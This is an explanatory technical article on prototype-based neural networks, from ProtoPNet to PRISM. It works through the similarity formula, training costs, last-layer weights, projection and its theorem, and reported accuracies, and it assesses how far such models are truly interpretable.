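# Prototype networks from ProtoPNet to language models

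## Classifying by comparison with stored examples

A prototype network is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring how closely it resembles a set of learned reference points, called prototypes. Training keeps each prototype at or near the network's internal representation of real training examples, so a person can look at those examples and see what the network compared the input with. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) made the idea work on photographs of birds and cars with a network called ProtoPNet. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended it to language models with a design called PRISM. Both designs are attractive because the resemblance to training data that is given as the reason for an answer is also used to compute it. How far this holds depends on details of the arithmetic.

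### From input to score

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel (or three, if the picture is in colour). An encoder, which is a stack of layers with adjustable weights, turns that list into a vector z = f(x), usually a much shorter one. The space in which these vectors lie is the latent space. The last layer is a matrix W with one row per class, and multiplying z by W gives one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ into probabilities that sum to one:

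p(k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Training usually measures the error in these probabilities with cross-entropy, which is the average, over the training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the loss on that example is about 0.1; at 1%, it is about 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in the encoder and W together, in small steps that lower the average loss. This procedure does not require any row of W or coordinate of z to mean anything to a person.

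A language model does the same thing over and over along a text. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. At each position t a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes a hidden state zₜ from the tokens so far. The output head, again a matrix W, turns zₜ into one logit per vocabulary token. So each position is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes, and the correct label is whichever token came next in the training text. The loss at that position is

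−log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

and no human annotator has to supply labels. One difference from image classification will matter a good deal. A photographed bird belongs to one species, while most contexts allow several reasonable next words, of which the training text happens to contain one.

### Reasoning from past cases

The idea of answering by comparison is much older than these networks. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe solving a problem by recalling a similar earlier situation and reusing what is known about it. Their example is a physician who examines a patient, remembers another patient from two weeks before, and reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They add that the patients should resemble each other in their important symptoms and not, say, in hair colour. In the variant used for classification, the class of the most similar past case becomes the answer.

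Prototype networks use only part of case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza expected a typical case to have more internal richness than a list of feature values with a class label, and they expected methods to be able to adapt an old solution to new circumstances. Prototype networks retrieve and reuse stored examples without adapting them.

The simplest machine version keeps every training example, finds the k closest to the new input and takes a majority vote among their labels. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that this nearest-neighbour method needs many distance computations, and that the nearest neighbours may be poor representatives of their class, which also makes them poor explanations. Prototype methods instead compare the input with a small set of learned prototypes. In learning vector quantization, an early prototype method, training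 moves the prototype nearest each example closer to it if the two share a class and farther away if they do not.

Raw pixels are a bad basis for such distances, so modern versions measure them in a latent space. Rudin and colleagues note that learning a latent space and taking straight-line distance in it amounts to learning the distance itself. This improves accuracy, but no one specifies which resemblances count, so training determines whether the network uses the symptoms or the hair.

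### Explanations inside and outside the computation

The case for prototype networks rests on a distinction that Rudin (2018) drew in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. One can train an opaque model and then build a second model or procedure to explain it (a post-hoc explanation), or constrain the model from the start so that its own computation serves as the explanation.

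Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that always matched the opaque model would be equivalent to it and could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% to distrust. An explanation can also match a model's predictions while giving a false account of how the model made them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions quite well. Saliency maps highlight the regions of a picture that influenced the output but leave out what the network did with those regions. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. Prototype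 networks are meant to avoid both problems, since the similarities they display are, in Rudin's words, "the actual computations of the model".

That claim is true of the model's last step, but Rudin's argument does not establish it for the earlier ones. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, list prototype networks among the built-in approaches and warn that such designs often constrain only some of the layers. Their example is attention in older language networks, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal representations of the words. The weights are part of the computation, but a recurrent network has already mixed information between words before they apply, so a large weight on one position need not mean that the word there was important. Similarly, a prototype network uses the distance to a prototype to compute the score, but the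 encoder that produced the two vectors being compared is as opaque as any other.

There is also a practical case for post-hoc methods. Madsen and colleagues argue that most companies use off-the-shelf general-purpose models and think about explanation later, so they never adopt methods that require a different architecture.

### Prototypes for whole images

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the network from which ProtoPNet descends. Its main test was MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. An encoder compresses the 784 pixels of each image to a vector z of 40 numbers. A prototype layer holds 15 vectors p₁, …, p₁₅ of the same length and computes the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from z to each. A matrix of learned weights combines the 15 distances into ten logits, one per digit, and softmax turns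 the logits into probabilities. Each prototype stands for a whole image. The network also contains a decoder, a second stack of layers that learns to rebuild an image from its vector. Passing a prototype through the decoder produces a picture that shows a person what the prototype looks like.

The training loss has four terms. Cross-entropy rewards correct answers and a reconstruction term rewards accurate decoding. The other two concern the prototypes, with m prototypes and n training images xᵢ:

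R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

R₁ pulls every prototype towards its nearest encoded training image. R₂ pulls every encoded image towards its nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data. Li and colleagues tested the two terms on the task of naming the viewing angle of computer-rendered cars. When they removed R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. The prototypes still looked like cars without R₂, but some were near duplicates and the set did not cover the range of inputs.

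The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. On MNIST the network scored 99.22%, against 99.23% for a plain network of similar design, a difference of one image in the 10,000-image test set. On the cars it scored 93.5% against 94.2%, a difference of one image in 154. Both tasks are easy by current standards, so these results don't show that the loss would be as small on harder ones.

Li and colleagues follow one test image, a handwritten 6, through the network. The three nearest prototypes all decode to 6s, one of them much closer than the other two, and the predicted probability of "6" is 99.99%. The network reaches this result mainly by eliminating the other digits. A prototype's weight towards the digit it resembles is usually strongly negative (about −11 for each of the three 6s and −25.66 for the 0). The network multiplies this weight by the image's distance from the prototype, so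 a large distance lowers that digit's logit. The image is far from the prototypes of the other digits, which lowers their logits, while the logit for 6 falls only a little. One prototype decodes to something like a 2, yet its largest negative weights are for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14), with only −2.69 for 2, so someone who saw the picture without the weights would misjudge its role.

### Why the decoder failed on photographs

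The decoded digits were sharp because R₁ holds each prototype near some encoded digit, and a continuous decoder turns nearby vectors into similar pictures. But some detail was lost even on the easy datasets. The decoded cars all had the same average colour, and decoded prototypes from a collection of clothing images lost their stripes and collars. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had discarded what the task did not need, and colour is indeed irrelevant to the angle of a car. The loss may instead come from the reconstruction penalty, which measures squared error per pixel. Where the vector leaves a detail undetermined, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possibilities. Averaging similar digits still produces a digit, but averaging over the backgrounds, poses and lighting of real photographs produces a blur.

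Chen and colleagues report that on natural photographs the decoder "fails to produce realistic prototype images". More generally, according to the review *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), nothing guarantees that a decoded prototype corresponds to a plausible instance. *AutoProtoNet* (2022), which added a decoder to a different kind of prototype network, had the same problem on a set of small colour photographs. Most of the decoded images were too blurry to help, probably in part because the photographs had low resolution.

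When a decoded picture is blurred, the viewer cannot tell whether the prototype is vague or the decoder is weak. The decoded picture also plays no part in the classification. A separate learned component produces it, which brings back some of the trouble with post-hoc explanations. Chen and colleagues removed the decoder and made each prototype equal to the encoding of a patch from a real training image. However, a real photograph may show more than the prototype stands for. *ProtoVAE* (2022), a later design that kept a decoder, illustrates this with photographs of house numbers. Many of these contain several digits, and so do the training images that ProtoPNet displays as its prototypes.

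### Two meanings of "prototype"

The same word has a second use in machine learning. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, were after a classifier that could take on new classes from one or a few labelled examples each. Their prototype for class k is the average of the encoded examples of that class:

cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the examples xᵢ in the set Sₖ

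The network gives a new input a probability for each class by applying softmax to the negative distances from z to the averages. When choosing among five unfamiliar classes of photographs with five examples of each, it was right 68.2% of the time, against 60.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Each class has only one prototype, its average, which need not resemble any actual example. Li and colleagues require a prototype to be identical or very close to a real training example, and this is the definition that matters for explanation. PRISM falls somewhere between the two, since its prototypes are cluster centres that training keeps close to real hidden states.

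The averages also make it easy to see how little the act of comparison achieves by itself. Snell and colleagues use squared distance, and expanding it gives

−‖z − cₖ‖² = −z·z + 2cₖ·z − cₖ·cₖ

The term z·z is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. Each class's logit is then the product of z with a fixed vector, plus a constant, just as in an ordinary linear output layer. In the network of Li and colleagues, the logits are weighted sums of squared distances, and the same expansion reduces them to a linear layer with one extra input, the squared length of z. Any gain in readability must therefore come from R₁, which ties the prototypes to real images, and from the means of displaying the prototypes. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, that comparison with prototypes does not make a model more interpretable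 than a linear classifier unless the prototypes are constrained, grounded and validated.

### What a prototype explanation has to settle

A statement of the form "this looks like that" therefore leaves three questions for anyone who wants to rely on it.

The choice of similarity formula matters. Snell and colleagues got much better results from squared distance than from cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The encoder matters more, because two inputs can be close in latent space without looking alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem in ProtoPNet using crafted noise and image compression.

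A prototype may equal the encoding of one real training example, lie near the encodings of a group of examples, or be the average of a whole class. The less closely the prototype matches the examples shown next to a prediction, the less informative those examples are.

The comparison with prototypes does not always determine the output. Le and colleagues describe methods that use prototypes during training but discard them before prediction, and others in which a second pathway to the output bypasses the prototypes. Of the 101 papers they analysed most closely, 26 offered explicit explanations by parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

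## How ProtoPNet turns similarity into a class score

The network of Li and colleagues compared whole images with whole prototypes, which works better for a centred digit than for a bird on a branch. ProtoPNet instead compares parts of images, so a bird's head may resemble one training photograph and its wing another. The network adds up these similarities to give each species a score. Chen and colleagues developed it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One of their examples is a clay-coloured sparrow, a small brown bird that looks much like a Brewer's sparrow.

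### From photograph to distances

The input photograph is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and replaces the pixels, layer by layer, with a coarser grid of longer vectors. Chen and colleagues took their encoders from three families of image classifiers (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They added two small layers, the last of which maps every output to a value between 0 and 1.

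The result is a feature map, a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. Each of the 49 cells is a patch and nominally represents the 32 by 32 pixels at the same position in the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes of its own, for a total of 2,000.

The prototype layer computes the squared distance between each patch z and each prototype p:

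d² = ‖z − p‖² = z·z − 2z·p + p·p

That comes to 98,000 distances for one photograph. The official code computes them using the expanded form on the right, because the middle term is an ordinary convolution with the prototypes as filters. A PyTorch forum user asked in *Similarity or distance?* why code that should measure distances was computing dot products. The code combines those dot products with the other two terms to get the distances.

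### From distance to similarity score

A small distance should count as strong evidence, so the network inverts the distances with the formula

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant. As *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) notes, ε prevents division by zero. Zero distances do occur, since a later training stage called projection makes every prototype equal to a patch of some training photograph. For that photograph the score reaches its ceiling, log(1/ε).

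Chen and colleagues report a score of 6.499 for one bird, which is possible only if ε is no larger than about 0.0015. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, used 0.000001 in their own version. With ε = 0.0001, three distances give these scores:

| Squared distance d² | (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 / 0.0101 = 100 | 4.61 |
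| 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.1001 = 10.99 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2 / 1.0001 = 2.00 | 0.69 |

The choice of ε matters only for near-exact matches, where lowering it to 0.000001 raises the maximum score from 9.2 to 13.8. The same change moves the score in the top row by 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged to two decimals.

For all other distances d, the score is very nearly log(1 + 1/d²). When d is small, each halving of d adds about 1.4 points, and as d grows, the score approaches zero. One excellent match can therefore outweigh many mediocre ones. The 6.499 above, for example, is more than the combined score of nine patches at a squared distance of 1. The score is never negative, so a part missing from the photograph adds almost nothing to a species' total but doesn't reduce it.

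The logarithm also makes ProtoPNet's scores nonlinear in the encoder's output, because it keeps the term z·z from cancelling when classes are compared. With plain squared distances, as in the few-shot networks of Snell and colleagues, z·z cancels and the comparison reduces to a linear layer.

Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per patch, and the network keeps only the highest. Since the score falls as distance grows, this is the score of the nearest patch. A sparrow's head therefore counts the same wherever it appears in the picture. For the sparrow photograph, the highest score was 3.954 for the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Solving the formula for squared distance gives about 0.02 and 0.31.

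### Adding the scores up

The last layer multiplies the 2,000 similarity scores by a weight matrix to produce one logit per species. It has no constant term, so each logit depends only on the scores and their weights. According to *Beyond L₂* (2026), designs in this family measure similarity in different ways but feed the result into the same kind of linear layer.

When training starts, a prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards every other one. The example below has only two species, with two prototypes each. The head scores are the real ones for the sparrow photograph, and the wing distances (0.1 and 1) are invented.

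| Prototype | Score | Adds to "clay-coloured" | Adds to "Brewer's" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured head | 3.95 | +3.95 | −1.98 |
| Clay-coloured wing | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
| Brewer's head | 1.45 | −0.72 | +1.45 |
| Brewer's wing | 0.69 | −0.35 | +0.69 |
| Logit | | 5.28 | −1.04 |

The logits differ by 6.32, so softmax gives the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of 99.8%. In the real network each logit has 2,000 terms, of which ten come from the species' own prototypes.

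Adding the scores treats each prototype as separate evidence, but several prototypes may show the same feature. Chen and colleagues show the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay, and all three are jay wings. If the wing in the photograph matches well, its match is counted three times in the total.

### Training the encoder and the prototypes

Training has three stages, which can repeat. Gradient descent first shapes the encoder and the prototypes together, projection then ties each prototype to a training patch, and a final step adjusts the last layer. During the first stage the last layer stays fixed at 1 and −0.5, and the loss is

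cross-entropy + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants that set the importance of two further costs. For n training images xᵢ with classes yᵢ, these are

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over patches z of xᵢ and prototypes pⱼ of class yᵢ

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖², over patches z of xᵢ and prototypes pⱼ of all other classes

The cluster cost for one photograph is the smallest of the 490 distances between its 49 patches and the ten prototypes of its own species. Lowering this cost pulls the closest patch and prototype together. The separation cost is the negative of the smallest of the 97,510 distances between the patches and other species' prototypes, so lowering it pushes the closest pair apart.

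Clst adapts the term R₂ from the network of Li and colleagues, restricting it to patches and to the correct class. R₁, which pulled each prototype towards real data, has no counterpart because projection does this instead. Sep was new, and without it a patch of blue sky or green leaf could serve as a prototype for many species at once. Clst usually gets a much larger weight (λ₁) than Sep (λ₂). In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis that applied ProtoPNet to breast X-rays, Carloni (2025) tried values between 0.6 and 0.9 for λ₁ and between 0.05 and 0.1 for λ₂.

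The cluster and separation costs place few constraints on the prototypes as a group. A photograph satisfies the cluster cost if one of its patches lies near one of its class's ten prototypes, so the other nine may be redundant or represent something irrelevant.

The costs also don't guarantee the well-separated clusters they are meant to produce. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026) retrained ProtoPNet with several similarity formulas. In the appendix, they divide images' similarity to prototypes of their own class by their similarity to prototypes of other classes, measured just before the first projection. A ratio above 1 would mean that the clusters had separated. With the original squared distance, the ratio was often between 0.5 and 0.7. The test is hard because the other classes have far more prototypes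 and so more chances of a close match. Even so, with cosine similarity the ratio was close to 1 throughout.

### Why the weights start at 1 and −0.5

Chen and colleagues fix the last layer in the first stage so that training has to reduce the error by changing the latent space. If a patch of a cardinal lies close to a jay prototype, the negative weight between that prototype and the cardinal class lowers the cardinal logit. This raises the cross-entropy, and gradient descent moves the patch and the prototype apart. If the last layer were trainable, training could instead reduce the error by changing the jay prototype's weights, and the prototype might end up as evidence for cardinals.

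The fixing matters, but the negative sign turns out not to. Let Sₖ be the sum of the scores of class k's own prototypes and T the sum of all 2,000 scores. Then

logitₖ = Sₖ − 0.5(T − Sₖ) = 1.5Sₖ − 0.5T

The term 0.5T is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The starting weights therefore give the same probabilities and training signal as weights of 1.5 for a species' own prototypes and zero for all others. In the sparrow example, the species' sums over their own prototypes are 6.35 and 2.14, and 1.5 times their difference is again 6.32. Resemblance to a jay would count against a cardinal even without a negative weight, because it raises the jay's logit and the probabilities must sum to one.

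The same holds for any scheme in which all the off-class weights are equal. Carmichael and colleagues describe a later variant, NP-ProtoPNet, that fixes the weights at 1 and −1. Its logits are 2Sₖ − T, so the species rank in the same order as they would by Sₖ alone. Negative weights affect the outcome only when they differ from one prototype to another, which first becomes possible in the final training step.

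### Removing the negative evidence

After projection, Chen and colleagues freeze the encoder and the prototypes and adjust only the last-layer weights wₖⱼ, which connect prototype j to class k. They minimise

cross-entropy + λ Σₖ Σⱼ |wₖⱼ|, with j running over prototypes that do not belong to class k

With everything else frozen, each training image is a fixed list of 2,000 scores, and the remaining problem is a standard logistic regression with a penalty. This problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. The penalty applies to 398,000 weights, but not to the 2,000 that connect prototypes to their own species. Because it uses absolute values, its push toward zero does not weaken as a weight shrinks, as a squared penalty's would. It therefore drives most of the penalized weights to zero or close to it.

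Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning of the form "this bird is a cardinal because it is not a jay". The digit network of Li and colleagues worked mostly this way. Such reasoning can give a class the highest score without any good match for that class, and it makes explanations very long. For a collection of 196 car models, Carmichael and colleagues report that a ProtoPNet explanation has 20 items if it covers only positive evidence and 3,920 if it includes the negative connections.

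The optimiser can remove the negative weights without changing any prediction, by raising every own-class weight from its starting value to 1.5 and setting every other weight to zero. It keeps a negative weight only if the weight helps to tell particular species apart by enough to outweigh its penalty. Chen and colleagues report that this optimisation step improves accuracy further, presumably because each weight can now take its own value.

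The penalty also discourages positive weights towards other species. Even if two sparrow species have nearly identical wings, each needs its own wing prototype. Some later designs drop this restriction and let classes share prototypes.

The result is a score sheet for each species, with ten photographs of parts, ten similarity scores, ten weights and a total. Softmax computes probabilities from the differences between totals, so one species' sheet can't explain its probability by itself. A sparrow species with many good matches can still get a low probability if another sparrow's total is higher. The model also assigns a label to a photograph that resembles nothing in the training set. With two species whose totals are 0.4 and 0.1, the first gets a probability of 57% on almost no evidence, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

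### Accuracy in 2019 and since

Chen and colleagues (2019) trained each network on photographs cropped to the bird, three times with a prototype layer and three times without one as a dense baseline. The table gives the mean accuracy on CUB-200-2011 in per cent.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Dense baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
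| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

The prototype layer helped the VGG networks and hurt the ResNets. Except for DenseNet-121, the differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. The best dense baseline scores two points higher than the best single ProtoPNet, a larger gap than Li and colleagues found on handwritten digits.

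Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong opaque model of the time. The combined score can still be read as a list of prototype contributions, though with 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. Combining several networks usually helps dense models too, so this result doesn't show that prototypes can be used without losing accuracy.

Cropping helped considerably, but it relies on boxes that people drew around the birds in both the training and test photographs. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% (VGG-19) and 75.7% (DenseNet-161), and three combined scored 80.8%. The highest score on full photographs in the paper's comparison was 86.5%, from MA-CNN, a network that highlights parts of the bird but has no prototypes. In identifying car models, the combined network came closer to its best rival, scoring 91.4%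 against 92.8%.

These figures are probably a little too high. Carmichael and colleagues inspected the original code and found that test accuracy influenced when training stopped. They came near the published accuracies but could not reproduce them. Carloni likewise notes that the original work chose its best model and measured its performance on the same images. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) used separate images to choose among their trained models. Choosing by test accuracy instead would have added 0.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the encoder.

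By 2026 the main advance had come from the similarity formula and from better tuning. Moffett and colleagues found that cosine similarity improved accuracy in all five prototype architectures they tested. For the original ProtoPNet on full photographs, their search for good training settings led to these results, again in per cent:

| Encoder | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
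| VGG-19 | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 86.5 |

The squared-distance networks with VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 did worse than in 2019. Moffett's appendix gives one probable reason, which is that the original had a much longer training schedule. The ResNet-50 figures are not comparable with the older ones because that encoder had already trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of wild species.

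With cosine similarity and this encoder, the original design matched or beat the four more elaborate ones, which scored between 82.5% and 86.5%. Much of the apparent progress from newer architectures may therefore have come from their similarity measure. The gap to dense networks has narrowed but may not have closed. For ResNet-34 on full photographs, Willard and colleagues list 76.0% for the dense baseline, 72.4% for the original ProtoPNet and 74.4% for their tuned version with cosine similarity.

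Snell and colleagues found the opposite for few-shot learning, where squared distance was clearly better. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the length of the encoder's vectors dominates the squared distance in ProtoPNet, and cosine similarity removes that influence. Moffett tests this in an appendix by scaling all vectors to the same length before taking squared distances. On bird photographs, this recovered most of cosine similarity's advantage for two encoders (77.8% with DenseNet-161 and 85.8% with ResNet-50) but none of it for VGG-19, which scored 67.3%. Vector length therefore explains a large part of the advantage, but not all of it.

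### Which steps a person can check

Every step after the feature map is open to inspection. Given the patches, the prototypes and the weights, a person could recompute every distance, score and total by hand and get the same answer as the network. Saliency maps don't allow this, and in this sense Chen and colleagues are right to call the reasoning process transparent.

The encoder produces the patches, and the reader cannot check how it does so. A squared distance of 0.02 measures how far apart two lists of at least 128 numbers are, and none of those numbers has a known meaning. The reader can confirm that the sparrow's head is close to the prototype, but not whether the shape of the beak, the stripes on the crown or the blur behind the bird made it so. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* tries to explain the similarity with a second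 method that describes prototypes in terms of colour, shape, texture and contrast. That method runs after training, so it is the kind of post-hoc explanation that ProtoPNet was meant to make unnecessary.

Most of the model's ability to tell species apart also comes from the opaque part, the encoder. In the 2026 results for squared distance, the same readable steps gave 69.2% accuracy with one encoder and 84.5% with another that was trained on more wildlife data.

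The cluster cost also rewards the encoder for placing any feature that marks a class near a prototype, even if people would see no resemblance. *PIP-Net* (Nauta et al., 2023) gives an example with clip-art pictures of two children who are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype that is equally close to the sun and the dog, although a person would expect a separate prototype for each.

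ProtoPNet assumes that a patch stands for one region of the photograph. Chen and colleagues show where a match occurred by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest 5% of values. But each layer of a convolutional network mixes neighbouring cells, so the area that can influence one patch grows with depth. Carmichael and colleagues calculate that in most of the encoders used for such networks, every patch depends on every pixel. The smallest average they found was for VGG-19, where a patch depends on about 70% of the image. A box around the sparrow's head may therefore mark a score that the wing and the branch also influenced.

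They add a thought experiment in which the encoder swaps the rows and columns of its feature map. Because the maximum ignores position, every score and prediction would stay the same, but the boxes would land in the wrong places. The prediction therefore depends on the scores and not on the boxes. Real encoders tend to preserve position, and pixels near the centre of a patch's area usually have the most influence, so the boxes are often a reasonable guess.

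An encoder with fewer or smaller layers can make the boxes exact, because each patch can then depend only on a limited area of the image. Carmichael and colleagues built such networks and tested them on car models. Accuracy was 86.4% when a patch could depend on 70% of the image and 80.1% when it could depend on 16%. The encoders also differed in depth, so the smaller area may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

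## How projection ties a prototype to a training image

The box on a test photograph shows only the "this" of "this looks like that". The "that" is a picture from the training set, and ProtoPNet obtains it through projection. Gradient descent leaves each prototype as a free vector, which need not be the encoding of anything. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch from the training photographs of its own class:

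pⱼ ← argmin ‖z − pⱼ‖², over all patches z of the training images in pⱼ's class

Here argmin means the patch that gives the smallest distance. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, and each photograph has 49 patches, so a sparrow prototype has roughly 1,470 candidates. The search takes little computation, and Chen and colleagues compare the amount to that of an ordinary network layer.

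The original ProtoPNet projected its prototypes only after 10, 20 and 30 passes through the training data, according to *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which applies the design to recordings of brain activity. Between projections, the prototypes moved freely. Every update to the encoder also changes the encodings of all the photographs, so further training breaks the match between prototypes and patches. A prototype in the finished network equals the encoding of a real patch only because the last projection comes after the last change to the encoder. The final adjustment of the last-layer weights changes neither the prototypes nor the encoder.

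Projection makes it possible to show a real picture for each prototype without a decoder. To find the picture, Chen and colleagues run the source photograph through the network and crop it to the box around its highest similarity scores, just as they mark a match on a test photograph. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes a later network, ProtoTree, that erases all scores but the highest before enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph. The two methods can therefore produce different crops for the same vector. Projection makes the prototype equal to the vector of a training patch, but the crop may leave out pixels that influenced that vector, as Carmichael and colleagues showed.

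### A theorem about small moves

Moving the prototypes changes the similarity scores and may change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly before projection, and for each prototype let d be its distance from the nearest patch of that photograph. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The patch nearest to each prototype before projection is still the nearest afterwards.
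- No prototype moves far. For some number δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class moves by at most (√(1+δ) − 1)d, and d is at most √(1−δ). Each prototype of another class moves by at most θd − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ), and ε is the small constant in the similarity formula.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- The last layer gives a prototype a weight of 1 towards its own class and 0 towards the others.

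Under these assumptions, the logit of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and no other logit rises by more than Δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if the top two logits are at least 2Δ apart. With ten prototypes per class, the numbers are as follows. The last column gives the largest distance that a prototype of the correct class may move.

| δ | (1+δ)(2−δ) | Δ | Required gap 2Δ | Largest move |
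|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 13.9 | close to 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 7.37 | 14.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 8.11 | 16.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.65 | 2.23 | 8.01 | 16.0 | 0.17 |
| close to 1 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 13.9 | close to 0 |

The theorem's bound on how far the correct logit can fall stays above 6.9, however little projection moves the prototypes. A gap of 13.9 between two logits means the network assigns the top class about a million times the probability of the runner-up, so the theorem covers only extremely confident predictions.

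These gaps are still well below the largest score a class can reach. With ε = 0.0001, one prototype scores at most 9.21, so ten could total 92.1, but only for a photograph that matches all ten exactly. More typically, a bird might be at a squared distance of 0.1 from each prototype of its own species and 1 from each prototype of another species. The totals are then 24.0 and 6.9, and the gap of 17.0 is just large enough for the theorem to apply. If the bird's squared distance from its own prototypes is 0.2 instead, the gap shrinks to 11.0 and the theorem no longer applies, although the network would still give the right species a probability above 99.99%.

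The last assumption uses weights of 0, but ProtoPNet uses −0.5 when projection first takes place. This difference only multiplies every gap by 1.5, so the required gap in the network's own logits is between 20.8 and 24.3.

Much of the weakness comes from how the bound combines two worst cases. If projection changes a patch's distance from d to d′, the score falls by

log((d′² + ε) / (d² + ε)) + log((d² + 1) / (d′² + 1))

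The theorem's bound allows log(1+δ) for the first term and log(2−δ) for the second. But a prototype's score falls only if the distance grows, which makes the second term negative. The loss per prototype is therefore at most log(1+δ), which, unlike the theorem's bound, shrinks to zero as the moves get smaller. A similar argument limits the gains of the other classes. For δ = 0.1, a gap of about 2 would then be enough, instead of 14.7.

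A tighter bound doesn't help if the prototypes move too far for the assumptions to hold. Chen and colleagues expect the cluster cost to keep the moves small, but this cost doesn't affect a prototype that is never the closest one to a photograph. Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, trained ProtoPNet without projection and measured how far its prototypes were from the patches that would have replaced them. The distance was 1.36 on birds and 1.16 on cars, about eight and seven times the largest move that the theorem allows for the correct class. These figures come from one encoder and only ten training passes, but they are so far outside the limit that the theorem probably has little relevance to real networks.

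Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a network can use projection without losing accuracy. Peng and colleagues list ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds as 79.2% with projection and 79.8% without it, and on cars as 86.1% with and 89.9% without. The large difference on cars may be misleading. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) lists the same 79.2% and 86.1% in a comparison of published results, so Peng and colleagues may have taken their figures for projection from the literature and compared them with a new training run. In their own network, ProtoSolo, projection lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on birds and 0.4 on cars.

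### Equality, nearness and cause

Projection ties a prototype to training data by making its vector equal to one from a training example. People may also use "tied to training data" to mean that the prototype lies near many training examples or that those examples caused the prediction, but projection guarantees neither.

A prototype can equal one patch and still be far from all others, for instance if the patch comes from an unusual photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore also list the patches in the whole dataset that are closest to a prototype. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, they were yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. When the nearest training patches came from a mixture of species, the prototype usually represented background, and they could remove it automatically.

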